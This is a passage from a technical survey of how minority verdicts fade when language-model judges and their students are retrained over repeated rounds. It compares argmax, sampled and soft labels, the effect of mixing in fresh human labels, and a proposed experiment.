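Anshumann and colleagues instead propose sampling from the judge's distribution a fixed number of times and storing how often each option came up. With 20 draws, "self-harm" has a 54% chance of being missing from this comment's record. When it does appear, it gets at least 0.05. Its average over many records, including those where it is missing, is the correct 0.03.

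They compared both methods by training a language model with 300 million parameters on the next-token probabilities of a model ten times larger. In the table, "angle" is the difference in direction between each method's gradient and the gradient from the full distribution.

| Stored for each token | Loss | Calibration error | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 12 options | 2.87 | 4.7% | 58° |
| Top 50 options | 2.80 | 2.2% | 48° |
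| Top 300 options | 2.76 | 1.5% | 30° |
| About 12 options drawn at random | 2.75 | 0.8% | 4° |
| Full distribution | 2.75 | 0.7% | 0° |

Training a student on 12 randomly drawn options worked about as well as training it on the full distribution. Training on the 12 most likely options did worse than ordinary training without a teacher, which had a loss of 2.81. The result held for a student with 3 billion parameters, where calibration error was 4.7% with the top 12 and 0.2% with either random draws or the full distribution. Calibration concerns the probabilities themselves, so this evidence bears on minority verdicts more directly than most work on distillation does. However, it covers only one round of training, in which students learned to predict ordinary text, not a judge's verdicts.

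Over several rounds, storing only the top $K$ options makes each student overconfident in those options, and a student that doesn't fit its targets exactly can lose further verdicts later. Random storage brings drift back, because it amounts to sampling several labels per comment. With 20 draws on each of 100 similar comments, a student that pools all 2,000 labels would take about 1,400 rounds of drift to halve the split between two verdicts. A student that memorises each comment has only 20 draws to learn from, so the same change would take about 14 rounds.

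A simple way to repair the cut-off is to store the leftover probability as one extra option, so that the example becomes 0.62, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.08 for "other". With 50 stored options, this "ghost token" reduced the calibration error from 2.2% to 0.4%, though the loss of 2.77 was still slightly worse than with the full distribution. The student divides the 0.08 between "threat" and "self-harm" according to its own existing probabilities, so repeated rounds would preserve the total for rare verdicts, but the split between them would depend on the student's prior. Spreading the leftover evenly over all options also fixed calibration but raised the loss to 2.85.

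Rounding also cuts off small probabilities, but more crudely. If developers store probabilities to one decimal place, the 0.025 probability of "harmful" for each of the 800 clearly acceptable comments in the invented collection becomes zero. This removes 20 of the 100 "harmful" verdicts expected from sampling, so their share falls from 10% to 8%. Storing three decimal places would avoid this loss and take almost no extra space. A judge that gives its probabilities only in round numbers causes the same loss before anything is stored.

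### Mixing the original labels back in

Blurring continues because each round's targets come only from the previous student. Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance*, studied what happens if the original labels stay in the mix. In each round after the first, the target is

$$\alpha\, y + (1 - \alpha)\, y^{(t-1)}$$

where $y$ is the original label, $y^{(t-1)}$ is the last student's prediction and $\alpha$ is the weight on the original. Suppose that one round keeps a fraction $A$ of some pattern in its targets. If $B_t$ is the fraction of the original pattern left after $t$ rounds, then

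$$B_t = A\,\big((1-\alpha) B_{t-1} + \alpha\big)$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the pattern shrinks to nothing, as in the analysis by Mobahi and colleagues. With any larger $\alpha$ it settles at a value above zero. Setting $B_t = B_{t-1}$ gives

$$B_\infty = \frac{\alpha A}{1 - (1-\alpha) A}$$

Borup and Andersen study regression with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights. In their setting, $A = d/(d+\lambda)$, so $B_\infty = d/(d + \lambda/\alpha)$. Endless rounds are therefore equivalent to one round with a penalty $1/\alpha$ times as strong. The next table applies the formula to the borderline comment, with a dataset mean of 0.10 and $A = 0.9$.

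| Weight on original labels ($\alpha$) | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

A weight of 0.2 on the original labels keeps almost two-thirds of the gap between the comment and the mean, however long the loop runs. Developers can do this with little extra work by saving the first judge's soft labels. Mixing in argmax labels instead would pull the minority verdict towards zero. The method works only for comments that have an original label, so if a loop brings in new comments each round, the first judge would need to label those too.

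Borup and Andersen also derive the $\alpha$ that minimises prediction error in each round, and a quick way to estimate it for neural networks. If the original labels are noisy, this weight may be low, because replacing them then improves accuracy. But a low weight would also let contested comments fade.

### How many rounds to run

Most research on this question measures accuracy or squared error, and it gives no single figure for the effect. In *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, Pareek, Du and Oh (2024) prove that in linear regression, several rounds can reduce excess risk (the error beyond the unavoidable minimum) further than one round can, by a factor as large as the number of input features. On real regression tasks, repeated self-distillation reduced squared error by up to 47%.

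Takanami and colleagues tuned the settings at every round and found that the benefit of more rounds depends on the amount of data. With very large or very small datasets, three rounds did about as well as ten. With medium-sized ones, the error kept falling slowly. When every round used a very strong penalty and the data were scarce and noisy enough, the error eventually rose to 50%, the same as guessing. The useful signal peaked in the first few rounds while the noise kept growing, and stopping at that peak did nearly as well as tuning everything. These results come from the replica method, a statistical physics technique that has not yet been rigorously justified for this problem, but simulations agreed with them.

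A single round at a well-chosen temperature may also replace many rounds at temperature 1. Zhang and Sabuncu trained one generation of students at different teacher temperatures, and the best of these beat all ten generations at temperature 1 on accuracy. Temperatures that were too high made the probabilities worse.

Soft labels themselves contributed little to accuracy in Takanami and colleagues' analysis. When the original labels contained no errors, one round of self-distillation lowered the classification error by less than 0.4 percentage points. When labels were noisy, argmax labels improved accuracy nearly as much as soft ones in most settings. The pattern was similar for photographs of cats and dogs with 40% of the labels flipped, although soft labels had a larger relative advantage when there was less data.

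Those gains come from removing wrong labels. If the loop starts from single sampled verdicts, a round or two of soft-label training can bring the student's probabilities closer to the true split among readers, because the student averages over similar comments. If it starts from good soft labels, there is less noise to remove, and each round adds blurring and confidence errors. Accuracy could keep rising while that happens, so it would be safer to compare each student with human vote shares on a fixed set of test comments, and to stop when its probabilities move away from those shares or it gets worse at identifying contested comments.

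## Feedback experiments and the effect of fresh human labels

Developers can add new human labels in each round and keep their old training data, so the loop doesn't have to be fully closed. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) worked out how far a share can move when each round mixes new human labels with a model's own outputs. They then tested the result by retraining models for up to 90 rounds. Their experiments compare the most likely outputs with sampled ones but don't include soft labels.

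### Nurses, doctors and a limit on the damage

Taori and Hashimoto give the example of a dataset of photographs of women who work in health care, with twice as many nurses as doctors. Nothing in the photographs shows which job a woman has. The most accurate classifier therefore labels every new photograph "nurse", because that is always the likelier answer. Adding those labels to the training data increases the nurses' share. A model that samples its labels would label two-thirds of the new photographs "nurse" and leave the share unchanged. The "doctor" label is in the same position as the "harmful" verdict on the borderline comment, with 33% instead of 30%.

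Taori and Hashimoto call a training procedure consistently calibrated if the share of some property in a model's outputs stays close, on average, to the share in its training labels. This has to hold for any labels that the same kind of items might have. The calibration error $\delta$ is the largest gap that the definition allows. If each round adds $m$ human labels and $k$ model labels, they prove that the expected share in the model's outputs never differs from the human share by more than

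$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

The reasoning takes three steps. Let $b$ be the gap between the share in the training data and the human share.

1. A model trained on this data adds an error of at most $\delta$, so its labels are off by at most $b + \delta$.
2. The new human labels are right on average, so a new batch as a whole is off by at most $k(b+\delta)/(m+k)$.
3. The gap stops growing when new batches are no further off than the existing data. Setting $b = k(b+\delta)/(m+k)$ gives $b = k\delta/m$, and adding the model's own error $\delta$ gives the bound.

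With an error of 0.02 and 80% model labels, $k/m$ is 4. The training data can differ from the human share by at most 0.08, and the model's outputs by at most 0.10. With 50% model labels, the limit for the outputs is 0.04. Without new human labels, $m$ is zero and the formula gives no limit.

The theorem assumes that the items and the human labels come from the same distributions in every round, and that the calibration error doesn't grow as the dataset does. It limits only the average over many possible runs, so sampling at temperature 1 can have zero calibration error while the share in any single run drifts a long way. Because the theorem concerns a share, a model could satisfy it and still be wrong about which comments are contested.

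Sampled labels have a small calibration error whenever the model has learned the probabilities in its training data well, but this isn't guaranteed for argmax labels. If a group of comments is split 70/30 between two labels and the student can't tell the comments apart, its error under the argmax rule is 0.30. When 80% of the labels come from the model, the bound is then 1.5, which is uninformative because the quantity it bounds can't exceed 1.

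### Dogs, cooking and quotation marks

Taori and Hashimoto ran three experiments. Each round added 5,000 examples to the training data. The latest model labelled either 80% or 50% of these in the first two experiments, and 80% in the main version of the third. They then retrained the model on all the data accumulated so far.

The first experiment used CIFAR-5m, a set of millions of small synthetic images in ten classes. The researchers made half of the images dogs, nine times as many as in any other class. An image classifier's training set grew from 50,000 labelled images to 500,000 over 90 rounds. The classifier used its top predictions as labels (argmax labels), yet the share of dogs in its predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points with 80% model labels and 0.3 points with 50%. Accuracy also rose, by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the training set was growing.

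That stability depends on how recognisable the classes are. The classifier was about 94% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so few were hard to classify. Networks that fit their training data exactly also tend to reproduce its label shares, as Nakkiran and Bansal had conjectured. The growing dataset helped stability too. When Taori and Hashimoto trained each model on a random 50,000 of the available images, the share of dogs rose further and came closer to the theoretical limit.

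The second experiment used imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with an activity and the people and objects involved. A majority vote combined the several annotations for each photograph, which removed some disagreement before the feedback loop began. In activities for which 60% to 80% of the labelled people were women, women made up 70% of the labels but 90% of the first model's predictions. After 16 rounds, their share of the predictions was 97% when 80% of the labels came from the model and 95% when 50% did.

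The first model added 20 points of that increase before any feedback, and the loop added only 7 or 5 more, partly because there was little room left. The effect on minority labels was still serious. Men fell from 30% of the data to 3% of the predictions, and in categories where women had 20% to 40% of the labels, their share fell below 10%. The loop therefore exaggerated each activity's initial majority, whether men or women, rather than favouring one gender throughout.

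The theorem is also uninformative when the initial error is 0.20, because with 50% model labels it allows the share to move by 0.40, from 70% to an impossible 110%. Raising the share of human labels from 20% to 50% lowered the final figure by only two points, which suggests that more human labels do little to correct a model that exaggerates this much in a single step.

The third experiment compared two ways of generating text. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, learned to complete sentences from a dataset that contains many toxic ones. The experiment started with 20,000 examples and ran for 13 rounds, resetting the model to its pretrained weights each time. One version used nucleus sampling (top-p truncation) with a threshold of 0.9. The other used beam search, which keeps the ten most likely partial sentences at each step to approximate the most likely completion. Taori and Hashimoto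 used the number of quotation marks as a simple sign of repetitive text.

| | Nucleus sampling | Beam search | Beam search, overfitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks per completion, at the start | 0.4 | 2.5 | about 0.6 |
| After 13 rounds | 0.6 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Growth | about 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 1.4 times |

Beam search was much less stable, and its repetition exceeded the theoretical limit. This could happen because the researchers estimated the calibration error from the first model only, which can make the estimate too low. The contrast is smaller in relative terms than in raw counts, since the number of quotation marks in sampled text also rose by about half.

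Toxicity is closer to a minority verdict. A separate classifier rated 23% of the dataset's completions as toxic, but only 14.5% of the first model's. After 13 rounds, the figure was still 14.5% under nucleus sampling but had fallen to 11.5% under beam search. That fall may be welcome in a chatbot, but in a judge's labels it would mean that the loop had removed about a fifth of the harmful verdicts, after the first round of training had already removed a larger share.

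### Overfitting as a remedy

The last column of the table shows a counterintuitive remedy, which is to overfit the model. Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2 for five times as many passes over the data, at ten times the learning rate, until it had nearly memorised its training set. They expected this to make beam search behave like sampling, through the effect that Nakkiran and Bansal described. Repetition under beam search then stayed close to the level of nucleus sampling.

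Overfitting raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts new text, from 32 to 599. A quarter of the short word sequences (5-grams) in the overfitted model's output came straight from its training data, compared with 11% for ordinary beam search and 2% for nucleus sampling. Sampling gives the same stability without these drawbacks, so overfitting makes sense only when a system has to return its most likely output.

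For a judge, overfitting would keep the overall share of "harmful" verdicts roughly right but lose the information about which comments are contested.

### Adding 20% human labels in every round

Taori and Hashimoto's theorem gives an upper limit, but for the borderline comment it is possible to calculate where the share ends up. Suppose that a student pools many similar comments and that 30% of readers would call them harmful. Each round discards the old labels, and people supply a fraction $h$ of the new ones. If the judge currently gives "harmful" a probability of $p$, the next student learns

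$$p' = 0.30\,h + (1-h)\,g(p)$$

where $g(p)$ is the share of "harmful" among the judge's labels. Under the argmax rule $g(p)$ is zero for any $p$ below one half. With 20% human labels, the share is therefore $0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.06$ from the first round on.

Sampling at temperature 0.7 takes longer to settle. The share of "harmful" labels is 0.24 after one round, 0.11 after five and 0.087 after ten, where it stays. At that point the judge labels only 3.4% of the comments "harmful", so the share is $0.06 + 0.8 \times 0.034 \approx 0.087$. About 70% of the "harmful" labels then come directly from people.

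At temperature 1, $g(p)$ equals $p$ on average, so the expected share stays at 0.30. Exact soft labels give the same result without the sampling noise. The table shows the long-run share for different amounts of human labelling, and the amount needed to keep it at 0.25.

| Labelling rule | 10% human labels | 20% | 50% | Human labels needed for 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 83% |
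| Sampled at $T = 0.7$ | 0.04 | 0.087 | 0.22 | 61% |
| Sampled at $T = 0.9$ | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 31% |
| Sampled at $T = 1$, or exact soft labels | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | none |

Changing the labelling rule is far cheaper than buying enough human labels to offset a bad rule. With argmax labels, holding the share at 0.25 in a dataset of 100,000 comments would take 83,000 human labels per round, which leaves hardly any reason to use a judge.

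Human labels help more when the judge's own labels are nearly unbiased. At temperature 1, human labels stop drift from building up. With a hundred pooled labels, 20 of them human, a run's share typically stays within 0.08 of 0.30 however long the loop runs. In a closed loop, the typical distance from 0.30 is 0.14 after ten rounds and still growing. Human labels can also bring back a verdict that disappeared by chance, because people keep reintroducing it.

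With soft labels, human labels limit how far confidence errors compound. If each student exaggerates its log-odds by 10%, ten rounds without human labels lower the comment's probability of being harmful from 0.30 to 0.10. With 20% human labels, it settles at about 0.22. Human labels can also correct the judge's original mistakes, which exact soft labels would otherwise preserve. If half of all readers would call the comment harmful and the first judge says 0.30, the same 20% share of human labels raises the probability to 0.43 after five rounds and 0.48 after ten.

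All these figures assume that the student pools human and judge labels on similar comments. A student that memorises each comment does surprisingly well under the argmax rule. Suppose that a random 20% of the comments get a new human label in each round, and the judge relabels the rest. The judge's most likely label for a memorised comment is the one that comment last received, so past human labels survive until new human labels replace them. The share of "harmful" is 0.06 after the first round, then recovers to 0.27 after ten rounds and eventually to 0.30.

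This is the effect behind the overfitting remedy, and it has the same weakness. The dataset's share recovers, but each comment's label reflects only the judgment of the last person who saw it. To find out which of the two calculations applies, developers could have both people and the next judge label some of the comments, then check how often the judge repeats the human label.

### Replacing old labels or keeping them

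Taori and Hashimoto kept old labels instead of discarding them, which makes each new batch a smaller part of the training data. In the next table, the training data starts with human labels on a group of similar comments, 30% of them "harmful", and each round adds a batch of the same size. The table shows the share of "harmful" labels in the training data after ten rounds for a student that pools the whole group.

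| Labelling rule | Replace, no new human labels | Keep, no new human labels | Replace, 20% human | Keep, 20% human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 0 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Sampled at $T = 0.7$ | about 0 | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.20 |
| Sampled at $T = 1$, on average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Keeping old labels slows the loss considerably at temperature 0.7 but doesn't change the long-run share. As the original labels become a negligible part of the pool, the share approaches the same value as with replacement, which is zero without new human labels and 0.06 or 0.087 with 20%. The limit of $(m+k)\delta/m$ is also the same under both policies, since the three steps of the argument still hold if developers discard the old data.

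Keeping old labels does stop drift. With a hundred new labels per round at temperature 1, each batch moves the pooled share less than the one before. The share's typical distance from 0.30 never exceeds about 0.06, even with no new human labels. If each new batch replaces the old labels instead, one of the verdicts eventually disappears.

The drawback is that old mistakes also last longer. In the example where half of readers would call the comment harmful, replacing old labels with new ones, 20% of them human, raised the probability from 0.30 to 0.48 in ten rounds. If the developers had kept an initial batch of the first judge's labels and everything after it, the probability would have reached only 0.37. Keeping old labels is therefore the better policy when they came from people, but it has drawbacks as well as benefits when they came from a judge. It could also tie the judge to outdated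 standards if readers' standards change.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, compare the two policies in a setting where labels are continuous numbers, so neither the argmax rule nor sampling a verdict applies. They study variable screening, in which a program ranks thousands of possible inputs by how strongly each relates to the labels and passes only the top few to the final model. If model-made labels cause a relevant input to rank too low, it is dropped and no later training can use it. They measure lost inputs rather than minority verdicts, and the nearest equivalent for a judge would be losing a cue, such as a nickname that is an insult on only one forum.

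In the simplest version of their theory, the inputs are uncorrelated and each model learns from fewer examples than there are inputs. On average, one round then keeps a fixed fraction of the signal that separates relevant inputs from irrelevant ones. If that fraction is 0.8, the policies compare as follows after ten rounds:

- Replacing all the data leaves 11% of the original signal, and the figure goes on falling towards zero.
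- Using real labels for 20% of the examples in the screening sample leaves 29%, which falls towards 20%.
- Keeping all the earlier data leaves 82%, which falls towards 80%.

Keeping old data works much better here than it did with argmax labels. In this model, a student that has fitted all the earlier data produces new labels that agree with that data, so later rounds do no further harm apart from noise. The argmax rule adds new bias in every round, which old labels can only dilute.

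Zhang and Chen also tested the policies on a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene measurements. Mixing in 50% real labels and keeping old data both improved on replacement. When the final model trained on the loop's own labels, keeping old data gave the lowest prediction error with all three screening methods, although the selected inputs were less stable with one of them. According to their theory, neither policy guarantees recovery when correlated inputs lead to the wrong ranking.

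### Losses that ordinary tests miss

In Taori and Hashimoto's first experiment, accuracy rose while the share of dogs grew. Work from 2026 gives more examples of losses that standard measures don't show. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) trained an image classifier on its own labels for 25 rounds, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The first model learned from the correct labels, the second from an equal mix of correct and model labels, and all later ones from model labels alone.

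Zhang used soft labels but sharpened them at a temperature of 0.1, which made them argmax labels in practice. The borderline comment's 0.30 would fall to 0.0002 in one round. Accuracy peaked early and then declined. The average entropy of the predictions fell before accuracy did, and in many runs the model later stopped giving appreciable probability to some classes. Zhang tracked these averages but did not follow minority verdicts on individual images.

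Zhang repeatedly trained GPT-2 on generated text, once without a fixed supply of real text and once with 10% real text mixed in.

| Round | Entropy, no fixed real share | Perplexity | Entropy, 10% real text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 74.7 | 1.79 | 33.6 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

In the first two rounds without a fixed share of real text, perplexity improved while entropy fell by a quarter. A developer who looked only at perplexity would have thought the loop was working. With 10% real text, entropy fell sharply at first and then partly recovered, and perplexity stayed close to its starting value. This supports the general value of fresh human data, but next-token entropy is weak evidence of whether a judge would still recognise a contested comment.

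Zhang also tested how much real text it takes to repair a model after several rounds. The test used a single chain of a smaller model that writes children's stories, trained on text sampled at temperature 0.7 with a top-p threshold of 0.9. With 0.5% real text and a short training run, the second round's model recovered to a perplexity of 64, but the eighth round's model recovered only to 124. With 10% real text and four times as much training, both recovered to about 40. Adding human labels early therefore seems to require fewer labels and less training than waiting for visible damage. Zhang's main proposal is to adjust the amount of generated text according to the model's entropy, but a constant mixture with the same average amount did slightly better, with a perplexity of 10.9 against 11.9.

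A category's share of the data can also look acceptable while the examples in it change. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators on 128 examples per round, mixing fresh real images with images sampled from the previous generator and discarding everything older. In one test, 20% of the real images were bags and the rest were T-shirts. They used a fixed classifier to count all the bags and the typical bags, defined as those it scored at least as high as the median real bag.

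With 72 real images per round and some noise added to the generated ones, the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags after six rounds, but typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had turned some T-shirts into images that the classifier labelled as bags, and had made real-looking bags less typical. The researchers counted a chain as failed if typical bags ended below half their original share.

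| Noise added to generated images | Fresh real images, out of 128 | Chains that failed |
|---|---|---|
| No | 8 | 42% |
| No | 72 | 9% |
| Yes | 72 | 35% |
| Yes | 112 | 8% |

These outputs were sampled from generators trained without labels, so the study doesn't measure minority verdicts, but it does illustrate a risk in monitoring a judge. The share of comments labelled "harmful" could stay at 30% while the judge stops flagging veiled threats and starts flagging harmless sarcasm, and only human labels on individual comments would reveal the change. The table also suggests that no single share of fresh data is always safe. Without added noise, 72 real images per round held the failure rate to 9%, but with noise even 72 left about a third of the chains below the threshold.

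### An experiment that would compare all three rules

A brief search of preprints found no experiment that runs argmax, sampled and soft labels from language-model judges over several rounds. The closest studies each lack at least one element:

- Taori and Hashimoto ran many rounds, with one comparison of likeliest and sampled outputs, but without soft labels or judges.
- Wang and Li compared soft and argmax labels from recent language models without training a student on them.
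- Lu and Smith trained students on a language model's labels, but for one round only.
- *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes judges that learned from a stronger judge's quality scores, with about 164,000 training examples. It measures their agreement with that judge on 738 examples, again after a single step.

The calculations for the borderline comment are therefore predictions, and someone could test them with existing data. Kohli's sentence pairs would suit this because 100 people judged each one. Experimenters could use half of the votes as fresh human labels and the other half to measure the results. They could then check the predictions on the 990 conversations that people rated safe or unsafe, which are closer to moderation.

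One suitable design crosses the three labelling rules with two amounts of human labelling, none and 20%, and with the choice between replacing and keeping old labels. That makes 12 conditions. Five chains of ten rounds in each would take 600 training runs, which is a lot for a large model but manageable for one with a few billion parameters. Several details would affect whether the results mean anything:

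- The judge should answer directly, without written reasoning.
- Every student should start from the same pretrained model.
- In one further condition, every student should train on the first judge's soft labels. Any differences among those students come from training itself and not from feedback.
- The experimenters should sample at temperature 1 without truncation, and add a condition at 0.7 because many real pipelines use something similar.

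Repeated chains matter because models trained on a language model's labels vary a good deal between training runs. On political manifestos, Lu and Smith measured how well classifiers from different training runs agreed with each other, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The score was 84 for classifiers trained on human labels, 53 with labels from a 3-billion-parameter model and 44 with labels from a 7-billion-parameter one. With only one chain per condition, a difference between labelling rules could easily be one that a second chain would reverse.

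The experimenters would need to take at least four measurements in each round, on both the training items and items that no student trains on. They would measure the average probability of the verdicts that started in the minority, how far that probability is from the human vote share on each item, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement, and ordinary accuracy, mainly to show how much accuracy alone would miss.

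The comparison between sampled and soft labels is the hardest to predict because it depends on how many similar items a student pools and how much its training blurs them together. Estimating the number of pooled items for real judges takes only one round of training and would be useful even before anyone runs the full experiment.
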